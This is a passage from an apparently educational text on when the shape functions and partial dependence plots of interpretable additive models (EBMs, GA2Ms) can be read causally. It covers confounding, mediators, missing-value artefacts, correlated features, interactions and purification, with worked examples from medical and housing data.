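Of the 400 tutored pupils, 275 pass (69%). Of the 600 others, 500 pass (83%), so tutoring looks harmful. The back-door formula takes the pass rates for pupils who are behind and pupils who are not, and weights each by that group's share of all pupils. It gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 95% = 81% if everyone is tutored and 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90% = 74% if no one is. If being behind is the only confounder, tutoring raises the pass rate by 7 percentage points. The partial dependence plot of a model that fits the four pass rates would show the same 81% and 74%.

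For a yes-or-no outcome, the match requires $F$ to be a probability. A shape function in log-odds instead concerns the change in log-odds for a case whose other features stay the same. Even without confounding, this can differ from the change in the whole population's log-odds, though the difference is small when the outcome is rare.

### The back-door condition

Whether $x_C$ is suitable depends on how the variables influence one another. To check, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The back-door condition then has two parts:

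1. None of the adjusted variables is an effect of the feature, directly or through other variables.
2. The adjusted variables block every back-door path. A back-door path is a route between the feature and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing *into* the feature. After that, it may follow arrows in either direction.

Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless the variable is a collider on that path. A path with a collider is already blocked, and holding the collider or one of its effects fixed can open it.

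In the school example, being behind influences both tutoring and passing, so there is a back-door path from tutoring through being behind to passing. Holding "behind" fixed blocks this path. Now suppose being behind affects who gets tutored only because teachers recommend tutoring to pupils who are behind. Holding the recommendation fixed would also block the path, even though a recommendation by itself doesn't help anyone pass. So the model doesn't need a column for every common cause, as long as it has columns that block each back-door path.

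*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) shows that the common rule of thumb of adjusting for everything that came before the feature can go wrong. In one example, the question is whether one person's civic engagement makes another person more engaged later. Each person's personality affects both their own engagement and whether the two are friends. Friendship is therefore a collider, and a study restricted to friends will find a correlation between their engagement even if neither person influences the other.

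No statistic computed from the fitted model can show that the condition holds, so a causal reading of the plot depends on a defensible causal diagram.

### Overlap and a good model

Even with the right variables, the data must contain the cases that the formula compares, a requirement called overlap. If the school had tutored all 400 pupils who were behind, there would be no data to support the 50% in the table. A model would still produce a number for that cell by extrapolating from other pupils, and the plot would look complete. Zhao's (2024) slides, *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"*, list overlap, the absence of unmeasured confounding, and consistency. Consistency means roughly that a case that already has the value $v$ has the same outcome as it would if somebody had set it to $v$. The two ways of raising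 blood pressure are a problem for consistency.

The model must also predict well. Dassen, in *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, tested how much this matters by simulating data from known equations and fitting random forests to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cases. Dassen computed the true effect of each intervention by setting the feature to a value and recalculating everything that depends on it. When the back-door condition held, the partial dependence plots were close to the true effects but tended to bend away from them at the extremes of the feature, where there were few cases. The ends of a curve are therefore the least reliable part, even when the causal diagram is right.

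A model can predict well but wrongly divide the credit between correlated features, so good overall accuracy does not guarantee a good estimate either. One of the simulations at the end of this section has this problem.

Zhao and Hastie write that such plots can suggest causal hypotheses but "should not replace a randomized controlled experiment or a carefully designed observational study". Checking the back-door condition takes subject knowledge and deliberation, and they note that people who collect data for a prediction task usually neglect this.

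### Why one model can't answer for all its features

Suppose a feature A causes another feature B, with B rising by one unit on average for each unit of A. The outcome is

$$Y = A + 2B$$

plus random noise. An additive model with both features will learn a curve of slope 1 for A and a curve of slope 2 for B.

For B, the only other feature is A, a confounder. The model correctly holds A fixed, so the slope of 2 is the effect of raising B by one unit.

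The only feature other than A is B, which is a mediator. Raising A by one unit adds 1 to Y directly and also raises B by one unit, which adds another 2. The *total effect*, through all paths, is 3. A's curve shows only the *direct effect* of 1, the part that does not pass through B. Getting the total effect from a curve would require retraining the model without B, and the new model would have no curve for B.

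This is the formula $a + bc$ from the previous section, with $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 1$. We had no reason there to prefer one list of features over the other, but here the choice depends on the direction of the arrow between A and B. If A causes B, the total effect of A is $a + bc$, and if B causes A, it is $a$.

The data may not reveal the direction. If A and the extra variation in B are both normally distributed with equal variance, a world where B causes A can produce exactly the same data. The model would be the same in both worlds, but the total effects would differ:

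| Feature | Slope in the model | Total effect if A causes B | Total effect if B causes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

Only one of the two curves shows a total effect, and which one depends on the direction of the causal arrow.

Dassen simulated a similar case, in which a feature raises the outcome by 1 directly and by another 1 through a mediator. The true total effect is a slope of 2, but the partial dependence plots were much too flat. They were worst with 10,000 cases and the most noise, because with more data and more independent variation in the mediator, a model can separate the two features better. Its curve then gets closer to the direct effect of 1 and further from the total effect.

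Zhao and Hastie give an example with 398 car models from 1970 to 1982, where the outcome is miles per gallon. They treat acceleration as a result of the other features, such as weight and horsepower, so holding those fixed is correct when estimating its effect. Acceleration is strongly correlated with fuel economy, but the partial dependence plots suggest that its effect is small, and the estimated direction differs across three fitting methods. Zhao and Hastie treat country of origin, in contrast, as a cause of other features, including engine size. American cars in the data had engines more than twice as large as Japanese ones on average. The model with all the features, which suits acceleration, therefore can't estimate the total effect of origin, because that requires a comparison that holds none of the other features fixed.

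### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every number in a model the same way. The name comes from their papers, which often describe the patients in a first table and list the coefficients of a regression in a second. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain why the second table misleads people. Their real example is a study of whether violence at work leads people to use psychiatric drugs. Its Table 2 gives hazard ratios for violence, gender, age, cohabitation, education and income, with no indication that these may need different interpretations.

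They work through a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. Age influences smoking, both influence the chance of HIV infection, and all three influence stroke. The model is

$$\text{log-odds of stroke} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age}$$

Smoking and age are confounders for HIV, so its coefficient, $\beta_1$, is a total effect on stroke. But HIV is a mediator for smoking, so smoking's coefficient, $\beta_2$, leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. Age acts through both smoking and HIV, so its coefficient, $\beta_3$, leaves out the effects through both. Someone who compares the three coefficients to find the most important cause is comparing different quantities.

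The problem is worse if an unrecorded variable influences both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because the unrecorded variable is connected to HIV only through smoking, which the model holds fixed. But the smoking coefficient is now confounded. The age coefficient is also wrong, because smoking is a collider between age and the unrecorded variable, and holding it fixed creates a correlation between them that wouldn't otherwise exist. A team can therefore estimate the effect of HIV correctly and still report smoking and age coefficients that aren't effects of any kind.

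The same applies to pair terms, such as those a GA2M plots as heat maps. HIV might raise the odds of stroke more among smokers than among non-smokers because of the hidden variable. If so, persuading people to quit would not change how much HIV raises their odds of stroke.

Westreich and Greenland recommend reporting only the effect that the model was built for, or fitting a separate model for each effect. If the example has no hidden variables, estimating the total effect of HIV requires a model with all three features, estimating that of smoking requires a model with smoking and age, and estimating that of age requires a model with age alone. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a set of lecture notes on the website of the causal-diagram program DAGitty, gives the rule of thumb that usually at most one coefficient in a model is a total effect. But if an experimenter sets several features at random and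 independently of one another, for example, the curve for each of those features shows a total effect.

A set of feature plots is like a Table 2, usually with more variables. Most readers of the pneumonia GA2M will see its curves side by side in the same format, but the curves may not answer the same causal question. Age, for example, makes heart failure more likely, and the model has a separate term for heart failure, so the age curve could at best show a direct effect of age. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, says that the coefficients of adjustment variables are not worth reporting in a causal study. That advice is hard to follow with an additive model, because the curves make up the model and people need them to check its predictions.

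### When the outcome causes the feature

Sometimes the outcome causes the feature. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, studying longer raises a student's grade. A teacher can fit a model that estimates hours studied from grades, and the model may predict well. Its plot will show predicted hours rising with grade, but giving a student a few extra points will not change how long that student studied.

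A feature that is affected by the outcome can also distort the curves of other features. Suppose a model predicts grades from hours studied and the value of a present parents give afterwards. Each hour adds one point to the grade, plus some random variation, and the present's value equals the grade plus independent random variation of the same size. A linear model with both features gives each a slope of 0.5, even though the present has no effect on the grade and the true effect of studying is twice as large.

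Cinelli and colleagues note one exception. If studying had no effect, the slope for hours would still be zero with the present in the model. A model like this could therefore help test whether studying has an effect, but not measure how large it is.

The mistake is obvious with presents and harder to spot in a hospital database, where a column may not show whether somebody filled it in before or after the patient got worse. It helps to find out when each feature was recorded, starting with the ones that predict suspiciously well.

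### House prices in Boston

In *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air*, Harrison and Rubinfeld (1978) used data on 506 areas in Greater Boston to estimate what people would pay for cleaner air. The outcome is the median value of owner-occupied homes in each area. Zhao and Hastie use the same data to show how much a total effect can differ from a direct effect.

The feature is the distance to five employment centres. In the raw scatter plot, home prices tend to rise with distance. Zhao and Hastie fitted a random forest with all the features and drew individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve shows how the prediction for one case changes when one feature varies and the others keep their observed values. The average of these curves is the partial dependence plot. For distance, the curves instead fall, mostly below a distance of 2, and are fairly flat beyond that.

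Both plots can be right. Areas near the centres may have more crime, for instance, which lowers prices. If two areas have the same crime rate, schools and so on, buyers may well pay more for the one that is closer to work. On this reading, the scatter plot shows the total effect of distance and the ICE curves show the direct effect. In symbols, for a mediator $m$ and two distances $a$ and $b$,

$$TE = E[y \mid do(x = a)] - E[y \mid do(x = b)]$$

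$$CDE(m) = E[y \mid do(x = a, m)] - E[y \mid do(x = b, m)]$$

The second is the *controlled direct effect*, which compares the two cases with the mediator set to the same value $m$ in both. This effect can vary with $m$. If the true outcome is a sum in which distance appears only in its own term, the effect is the same for every $m$ and equals the difference between that term's values at the two distances. A shape function could show at most this effect for a feature whose mediators are in the model.

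Both readings require assumptions. Reading the scatter plot as a total effect assumes that nothing influences both an area's distance from the centres and its house prices. Zhao and Hastie argue that location is unlikely to be an effect of the other variables. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out an unrecorded common cause. For example, employers may have settled near the harbour or the railways, which could have affected house prices long before anyone commuted.

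Reading the ICE curves as a direct effect also requires that the mediators and the price have no hidden common cause. If they had one, holding a mediator fixed would create a false correlation. Cinelli and colleagues describe a well-known case that may be an example of this problem. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. If a non-smoker's baby is small, something else must have caused it, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, and that may be more dangerous than smoking, so the pattern probably doesn't mean that smoking protects small babies. In Boston, an unrecorded cause of both crime and low prices could distort the curves for distance in the same way.

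Overlap matters here too, because the curves include predictions for areas that are next to the centres but have the crime rate of a distant suburb, and there may be few or no such areas.

A causal question also has to specify the intervention. Moving an employer out of the city, building a new suburb and choosing a different house all change somebody's distance to work, but only the first two could change an area's crime rate. A family comparing two houses in otherwise similar areas cares about something close to the direct effect. A planner who wants to know how relocating employers would change prices needs the total effect, and a scatter plot from the 1970s is weak evidence of that effect.

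Zhao and Hastie's plots for air pollution, the subject of the original study, give more tentative evidence. With three fitting methods, predicted prices barely change as nitrogen oxides rise to about 0.67, then drop. Reading this as a total effect requires that pollution influence none of the other features. Zhao and Hastie find this reasonable, but one of the features is the share of lower-class residents, and if richer people leave polluted areas, pollution affects prices partly by changing that share. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

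### Causal dependence plots

Retraining without the mediators is one way to get a total effect. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, propose another that keeps the original model and adds a second one, a causal model of how the features influence each other. To draw a *total dependence* plot for one feature:

1. Set the feature to a chosen value for a case in the data.
2. Use the causal model to work out how the features downstream of it would change for that case.
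3. Run the original model on the altered case and record its prediction.
4. Repeat for the other cases and values, and plot the average at each value.

In the example with $Y = A + 2B$, raising A by one unit also raises B by one unit under the causal model, so the prediction goes up by 3. This is the total effect of A. The additive model's own curve for A still has a slope of 1, which is the direct effect.

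Skipping step 2 gives a *natural direct dependence* plot, in which the downstream features keep their existing values. ICE curves are drawn the same way, and Loftus and colleagues proved that the two are identical and that their average is the partial dependence plot. The word "natural" comes from Pearl, who defined the natural direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In a natural direct effect, each case keeps its own value of the mediator, whereas a controlled direct effect sets the mediator to one value for every case.

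Under the theorem, every partial dependence plot has a correct causal interpretation, but only as a description of effects on the model's *prediction*. Loftus and colleagues call this the result's most important limitation, since the actual outcome may not change in the same way.

They illustrate the gap with a simulation. Parental income $P$ influences a school's funding $F$, and both influence the starting salary $S$ of its graduates:

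$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}$$

If income goes from 0.5 to 1, funding rises on average from 0.25 to 2, and the total effect is to raise salary from 0 to 1. With funding held fixed, the same change in income would lower salary by 0.75. The partial dependence plot of a random forest trained on these data rises with income, so even its direction is wrong for the direct effect.

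Poor overlap is the likely reason. Schools with the same funding have parents with almost the same income, so the forest has hardly any data on the effect of income at a fixed level of funding. The forest's errors show no trend when plotted against income or funding, and the usual checks of a predictive model would not have revealed the problem.

Real data can produce the same kind of reversal between the two plots. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of other molecules. As the level of a protein called PKA increases, the partial dependence plot falls overall, while the total dependence plot rises. A biologist who saw only the partial dependence plot might conclude that raising PKA would lower the other protein, but the same network combined with a standard diagram of the cell's signalling predicts a rise.

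The method requires a causal model of the features. This model can leave out the outcome and needs to cover only the feature of interest and whatever lies downstream of it, but it must be right about those. In another simulation, Loftus and colleagues reversed one arrow in the causal model, and the total dependence plot became misleading even though the predictive model fitted the true relationship well.

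When an arrow in the causal diagram is uncertain, analysts can draw the plot under each plausible diagram. For a model that classifies breast tumours, a causal discovery algorithm could not tell whether cell size influences cell shape or the other way round, and the total dependence on cell shape changed noticeably with the direction assumed. In the salary simulation, removing only the arrow from parental income to school funding would make income's total effect on salary equal its direct effect, so higher income would lower salaries instead of mostly raising them.

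## Checking coding, fitting, correlated features and interactions

It makes sense to check whether a bump in a feature plot comes from missing values or the fitting algorithm before looking for confounders. Such bumps are common, and a causal diagram cannot help with them. Finding them takes only the data and some computing time, whereas finding a confounder takes knowledge of the subject.

### Missing values and empty stretches

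The first check is a histogram of the raw column. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, 91% of the patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, which means nobody measured it or somebody assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, a range that includes almost every healthy adult. The curve still runs straight across this range, as if it contained patients.

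Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, fitted an EBM to pneumonia records with the same gap. In their model, a heart rate of 0 adds −0.04 to the log-odds of death, and any rate from 38 to 125 adds +0.22. Because no cases fall in that range, the program fills it in from the abnormal rates on either side. If a nurse enters a true rate of 80 instead of leaving a 0, the patient's predicted odds of death rise by 30%. The predictions stay accurate as long as hospitals keep leaving normal rates out, but the middle of the curve is not evidence of how heart rate affects risk.

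The column for blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail, also contains zeros for patients without a measurement. The score is low at zero, and Caruana and colleagues think doctors usually don't order the test for patients who look healthy. If so, the low score reflects a doctor's impression of the patient, and a drug that lowered the patient's urea would not reproduce it.

A code such as 0 or −1 at least keeps the missing cases separate from the others. Many analysts instead fill the blanks with the column's average. Chen and colleagues show the effect of this in MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care patients. Their example is the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs get oxygen into the blood. They say values near 1000 indicate good lungs and low values indicate trouble. About 60% of the patients have no measured ratio, mostly because their breathing was visibly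 fine, and they are all assigned the average of the rest, 323.6. The EBM's curve drops sharply at that value and recovers just after it. A patient with a true ratio of 323 is in danger but gets the same low score as the unmeasured patients, most of whom were breathing well.

More sophisticated methods made this worse. MissForest and nearest-neighbour imputation estimate a missing value from the patient's other values, and both filled in ratios well below 1000. This mixed healthy patients with sick ones from 0 to 800, so the curve was too low over a long stretch instead of at a single point.

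An analyst can check a column by finding out what share of it was blank and what went into the blanks. A spike or dip at the column's mean or median is suspicious. Chen and colleagues built a detector that compares how sharply the curve bends at that value with bends elsewhere in the model, and it flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II. Refitting with the blanks in their own category is safer, though the analyst has to look up that category's score in the table because InterpretML's graphs omit it. Each curve averages to zero, so a score near zero means patients with a missing value do about as well as similar patients in general. A score clearly above or below zero means the decision to take the measurement itself predicts the outcome.

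A second model can help explain the blanks by predicting from the other columns whether a value is missing. For sodium and urea in MIMIC-II, these models had ranking accuracies of 0.98 and 0.99. The best predictor of a missing sodium value was a missing bilirubin value, because the blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium. Urea was missing more often in patients with a normal temperature, whose doctors may have seen less need for a blood test.

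Dividing a feature into ranges before training can also create jumps. In the 1990s, doctors on the pneumonia project divided age into ten ranges, including 64–68 and 69–72. A model trained only on these ranges cannot show a jump at 67, and it will show any steady rise in risk across these ages as a jump at 69. Caruana and colleagues found that a GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when they trained it on the doctors' ranges instead of the original numbers.

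### What the error bars leave out

Each error bar in the 2015 paper extends one standard deviation on either side of the curve, so even a well-calibrated bar would miss the true value about a third of the time. Caruana and colleagues computed the bars by bagging, which means refitting the model to resampled versions of the training data, in this case 100 of them. They call the bars "pseudo-errorbars" because bagging is known to underestimate how much the predictions of complex models vary.

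Fang and colleagues measured this problem by simulating 1,000 cases from known curves. They refitted an EBM 250 times to resampled data and built intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 29% of the time with 5 features and 51% of the time with 20.

Their own method changes how the trees accumulate. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree to the sum of the earlier ones, whereas their program keeps a running average. If $t_b$ is the tree fitted in round $b$ and $\lambda$ is the learning rate, the curve after that round is

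$$f_b = \frac{b-1}{b}\,f_{b-1} + \frac{\lambda}{b}\,t_b$$

Over many rounds, this average converges to a kernel ridge regression, in which each point on a curve is a weighted sum of the outcomes. The weights give a standard error for every point without refitting. On the simulated data, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. They were five to seven times as wide as the bootstrap intervals, partly because the fit was less accurate than the ordinary EBM's.

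Anyone reading a default EBM plot should therefore assume that the sampling noise is larger than the bars suggest, perhaps much larger. The new intervals can't yet replace the bars for the pneumonia model, because the theory so far covers only numerical outcomes, not outcomes such as death. The theory also assumes that the true relationship is a sum of single-feature curves with no sudden jumps, so it can't settle whether the jump at 67 in the age curve is real. Finally, it assumes that there are cases throughout the range of the features, which isn't true for heart rate.

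Neither kind of interval accounts for mistakes that occur in every refit. All 100 resampled versions of the pneumonia data have the same gap between 40 and 120, and if the program fills it in similarly each time, the error bars there will be short even if the fit is wrong.

### Equally accurate models with different curves

Refitting with another random seed takes a few minutes, and a wiggle that appears with some seeds but not others isn't worth explaining. Refitting with a different algorithm is a harder test, because each algorithm tends to produce certain shapes. For example, boosted trees produce steps, which splines round off because they join pieces of smooth curves.

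Caruana and colleagues also fitted splines to the pneumonia data. The spline curves for age, blood pH and temperature had the same broad trends as the GA2M's but less detail. Caruana and colleagues argued that the extra detail in the GA2M's curves was probably real, because the spline model was less accurate.

Later results weaken this argument. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared additive models on ten datasets, including the 14,199 pneumonia patients. On the pneumonia data, an EBM without pairwise interaction terms had an AUC of 0.853, splines 0.852 and logistic regression 0.837. If a smooth model predicts practically as well as a jagged one, accuracy is no reason to believe that the jumps in the jagged model's plots are real.

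The models disagreed more seriously on the COMPAS data, which record whether 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. Three additive models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, but two showed an effect of race and the third showed none. For length of stay, one model's plot was flat and another's rose steeply.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the programs divide credit between correlated features. A standard EBM fits the features in turn, so each one gets some credit. Chang and colleagues also built a greedy version that always fits the next tree to whichever feature helps most, and its curve for race was nearly flat. But when they removed race from the standard EBM and refitted it, the overall error rose by only 0.1%, so the other five features could make up for almost all of race's contribution to accuracy. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a feature doesn't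 matter, especially if the program is greedy or penalizes the use of many features.

To test which programs recover the true curves, Chang and colleagues kept the real features and generated new outcomes from known curves. Programs generally did best on curves that came from a program of their own kind. When the true curve for systolic blood pressure was smooth, the tree-based programs still drew a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. In the real data, the same programs draw dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors' treatment thresholds. The simulation shows that such a dip can appear without any threshold, so this explanation may be right but needs other evidence.

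Curves can also differ between models from the same algorithm. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) studies all the additive models whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best one. It plots 100 such models together for MIMIC-II, with a margin of 1%. Many of the curves follow similar trends, but some differ visibly. A rise that appears in nearly all the models is a reasonable candidate for a causal hypothesis. Where the curves differ, the data don't determine the shape, so explaining one model's curve would mean explaining an arbitrary choice.

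### How correlated features share the credit

Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so for every patient

$$\ln(\text{BMI}) - \ln(\text{weight}) + 2\ln(\text{height}) = 0$$

Suppose a model has a curve for each of BMI, weight and height. We could add $3\ln(\text{BMI})$ to the BMI curve, subtract $3\ln(\text{weight})$ from the weight curve and add $6\ln(\text{height})$ to the height curve. No prediction would change, but the BMI curve would rise by about an extra point between 25 and 35. If we reversed the signs, it would fall by about an extra point instead.

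This is an example of *concurvity*, which Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define as the existence of functions $g_1, \dots, g_p$, not all zero, for which

$$c_0 + g_1(X_1) + \dots + g_p(X_p) = 0$$

in all the cases. Approximate concurvity is much more common. The data then favour one division of the credit, but only slightly, so a small change in the sample or the program can move the curves a lot. In a linear model, a correlation of 0.9 between two features makes the standard error of each slope 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

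An EBM tends to split a contribution between features that are close substitutes. If a column appears twice and its true curve has a step of 0.6, each copy will get a step of about 0.3, so a reader who sees only one copy's plot would underestimate the feature by about half. Deleting one copy will bring the other back to 0.6.

Siems and colleagues ran a similar experiment with neural additive models, which use a small neural network for each curve. The outcome was equal to one feature, and a second feature played no part in it. When the two features were identical, the model used both. They then added a penalty for correlation between the terms:

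$$R = \frac{1}{p(p-1)/2}\sum_{i<j}\left|\text{Corr}\big(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\big)\right|$$

With the penalty, the model relied on only one of the identical features, and which one varied between random starts. When the correlation was 0.9 instead, the model relied on the right feature more often than the wrong one.

A table of correlations between the raw columns does not always reveal the problem. In another of their experiments, one feature was a normally distributed number, the other was its absolute value, and the outcome equalled that absolute value. The two features have zero correlation, but the values of the curves the model learned for them had a correlation of 0.92. The penalty reduced this to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy.

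Siems and colleagues argue that, of two equally accurate models, the one with less concurvity is preferable because its curves are easier to interpret. But penalizing concurvity can make the curves misleading about causes. If two correlated features both raise the outcome, their true terms are correlated too, and the penalty pushes the model away from those terms. The plots look tidier because the penalty favors one way of dividing the effect between the features when the data don't determine the division.

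The average $R$ can also miss strong correlations in a large model. The pneumonia data has 1,035 pairs of terms, so one perfectly correlated pair adds only 0.001 to the average. It is better to look at the largest correlations and to try predicting each feature from all the others. Trying to predict each feature would catch the pneumonia data's count of diseases, which ten other columns almost determine even if none of them is strongly correlated with it.

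Van Ness and colleagues dealt with correlated features in heart-failure records by selecting up to 50 of the 1,590 features before fitting their EBM. This makes the plots easier to read, but the remaining curves also reflect predictive information from the correlated features that were dropped. Accuracy gives little guidance about which features to keep, since the AUC with their preferred selection method was 0.823 with 10 features and 0.834 with 50. The method did not pick sex or race as important, but this doesn't show that they have no effect on heart failure, because other features may carry the same information.

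When a feature has close substitutes, it also helps to drop each substitute in turn, refit the model and see how far the feature's curve moves. Another useful check is to add up the terms that would change together in a real case. When a man who is 1.80 metres tall goes from 100 to 90 kilograms, his BMI falls from 30.9 to 27.8, so the model's score changes by the sum of the changes on the weight and BMI curves. That sum is the same however the program split the contribution between weight, height and BMI. It is still only an association, and the features may be correlated because of confounding.

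### Log-odds curves can move without any confounding

In models that add up log-odds, a curve can change when somebody drops another feature and refits, even if the two features are uncorrelated, so the change alone doesn't show that they were correlated. In the linear formula $a + bc$ from the 2015 study's section, a slope changes only if $c$, the relationship between the features, is not zero.

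Suppose the true log-odds of an outcome are

$$-2.5 + 2X + 3U$$

where $X$ is 0 or 1, and $U$ is a fair coin that has nothing to do with $X$. A model with both features gives $X$ a step of 2. If we leave $U$ out, the model can only learn the average risk at each value of $X$:

| | U = 0 | U = 1 | U left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk when X = 0 | 7.6% | 62.2% | 34.9% |
| Risk when X = 1 | 37.8% | 92.4% | 65.1% |
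| Difference in risk | 30.2 points | 30.2 points | 30.2 points |
| Step in log-odds | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The step for $X$ falls from 2 to about 1.25, even though $U$ is not a confounder. Averaging the risks brings them closer to 50%, where a change of 30 percentage points is a smaller change in log-odds than it is near 0% or 100%. Both steps are correct. The step of 2 compares cases with the same $U$, and the step of about 1.25 compares the two groups as a whole.

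The effect shrinks when the outcome is rare. With −7 in place of −2.5, the average risk is under 4% if $X$ is also a fair coin, and the step falls only to 1.95. With a common outcome, though, adding strong predictors can make the curves of other features steeper, even if those features are unrelated to the new predictors. Someone who compares a model with ten features to one with fifty could easily mistake the steepening for the removal of confounding.

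Comparing the models' partial dependence plots in probabilities instead of log-odds is a way to tell the two apart. In the example, both probability plots rise from 34.9% to 65.1%. If the curves differ in log-odds but not in probabilities, the change of scale probably explains the whole difference. If the probabilities differ too, either the dropped feature was correlated with the plotted one or one of the models fits badly.

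### A U-shaped curve from a missing interaction

When features are correlated, an interaction that the model leaves out can produce a strong curve for a feature whose average effect is zero.

Let $Y = X_1X_2$, where the features are standard normal with correlation $r$. Raising $X_1$ by one unit changes $Y$ by $X_2$. Since $X_2$ averages zero, the average effect of raising $X_1$ is zero, whatever its starting value.

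Now take the additive model with the smallest squared error. The features play identical roles, so it has the form $c + f(X_1) + f(X_2)$, and since $Y$ averages $r$, the constant $c$ is $r$. In the best fit, $f(x)$ must equal the average of whatever the other terms leave unexplained among cases with $X_1 = x$:

$$f(x) = E\left[X_1X_2 - r - f(X_2) \mid X_1 = x\right]$$

Among those cases, $X_2$ has mean $rx$ and its square has mean $r^2x^2 + 1 - r^2$. Try a curve of the form $f(x) = a(x^2 - 1)$, which averages zero as it should. The right-hand side becomes

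$$rx^2 - r - a(r^2x^2 - r^2) = (r - ar^2)(x^2 - 1)$$

The two sides match if $a = r - ar^2$, so

$$f(x) = \frac{r}{1 + r^2}\,(x^2 - 1)$$

At $r = 0.6$ the coefficient is 0.44, and the curve is a U that rises by about 1.8 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. $X_1$ and $X_2$ tend to be high together and very low together, so their product is large and positive at both ends, and the model fits this as a separate effect of each feature. Someone who read the curve causally would advise moving $X_1$ away from zero in either direction, which would have no effect on average.

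The model's accuracy does not reveal this problem. The additive model explains a share $4r^2/(1+r^2)^2$ of the variance in $Y$, which is 78% at $r = 0.6$. The shape also depends on the population, since the U turns upside down at $r = -0.6$ and the curve is flat at $r = 0$.

Adding the pair term for $X_1$ and $X_2$ corrects the predictions, and the heat map shows that raising $X_1$ helps when $X_2$ is positive and hurts when $X_2$ is negative. But the single-feature curve can keep its U shape, because a GA2M fits the curves before the pair terms. A reader who looks only at the curve will still misread the effect of $X_1$.

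The useful comparison is between the curve and the partial dependence plot of the whole model, including its heat maps. For each value $v$ of $X_1$, that plot averages $vX_2$ over all the cases. The average is always zero, so the plot is flat, as it should be. A clear difference between the two graphs means that pair terms matter for this feature. The partial dependence plot needs overlap because it averages over combinations such as a high $X_1$ with a low $X_2$.

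Refitting with more pairs than the default is also worthwhile, because a heat map can't show an interaction that the program never tried. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) describes a neural-network version of these models that considers a pair only if at least one of its features has an important curve of its own. In the example with $r = 0$, neither feature has one, so GAMI-Net would skip the only pair that matters.

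### Dividing the signal between curves and heat maps

Once a model has pair terms, the same predictions can come with very different curves. Suppose two drugs raise a score by 1, but only in patients who take both. All three of these models describe that fact exactly:

| Model | Step for drug A | Step for drug B | Pair term for neither drug | Pair term for one drug | Pair term for both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
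| All in the pair term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large single steps | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Purified | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

A reader of the first model might say that drug A does nothing by itself, and a reader of the second that it has a large effect which drug B undermines. Their models make identical predictions. (The purified model has an intercept of 0.25 and centred curves, so its scores also add up to 0, 0 and 1.)

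Some rule has to choose between these versions. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, define a pure interaction as the variation in the outcome that functions of fewer features can't express. Purification, the step that Van Ness and colleagues describe for EBMs, applies this definition to a fitted model:

1. Take the average of each row of the heat map, counting each cell in proportion to the cases in it.
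2. Subtract this average from the row and add it to the matching point on the single-feature curve.
3. Do the same for the columns with the other feature's curve.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then move the average of each curve into the intercept.

The model's predictions are the same whichever step the plot shows for drug A. The purified step of 0.5 assumes that the four combinations of drugs are equally common. If 90% of patients took drug B, whether or not they took drug A, the step would be 0.9. In both cases, the step is the average effect of giving drug A in that population, provided there is no confounding.

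With correlated features, the purified curve no longer has this meaning. For $Y = X_1X_2$ it is exactly the U derived above, because purification puts as much of the signal as possible into the single-feature curves. If an analyst gives equal weight to every cell of a grid centred on zero, the same procedure produces a flat curve. Lengerich and colleagues recommend weighting by the true distribution of the data but note that it has to be estimated. In their model of deaths in intensive care, the urea curve near 50 changed with the estimate they used.

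Purification matters most for programs that don't fit the single-feature curves first. On the COMPAS data, many of the effects one boosted-tree program learned directly had the opposite sign to those in a GA2M and purified models. In a model of California house prices, the raw heat map for latitude and longitude put the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed them. GA2Ms need less correction. For the intensive-care patients, purification barely changed the GA2M's age curve but noticeably changed the urea curve, because urea was in many pairs.

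GAMI-Net applies a similar rule during training by penalizing any overlap between a curve and the heat maps that involve the same feature. Yang and colleagues accept a small remaining overlap, so the division is approximate. Readers should find out which rule a program applied before comparing its curves with another model's.

### Age and cancer in the pneumonia model

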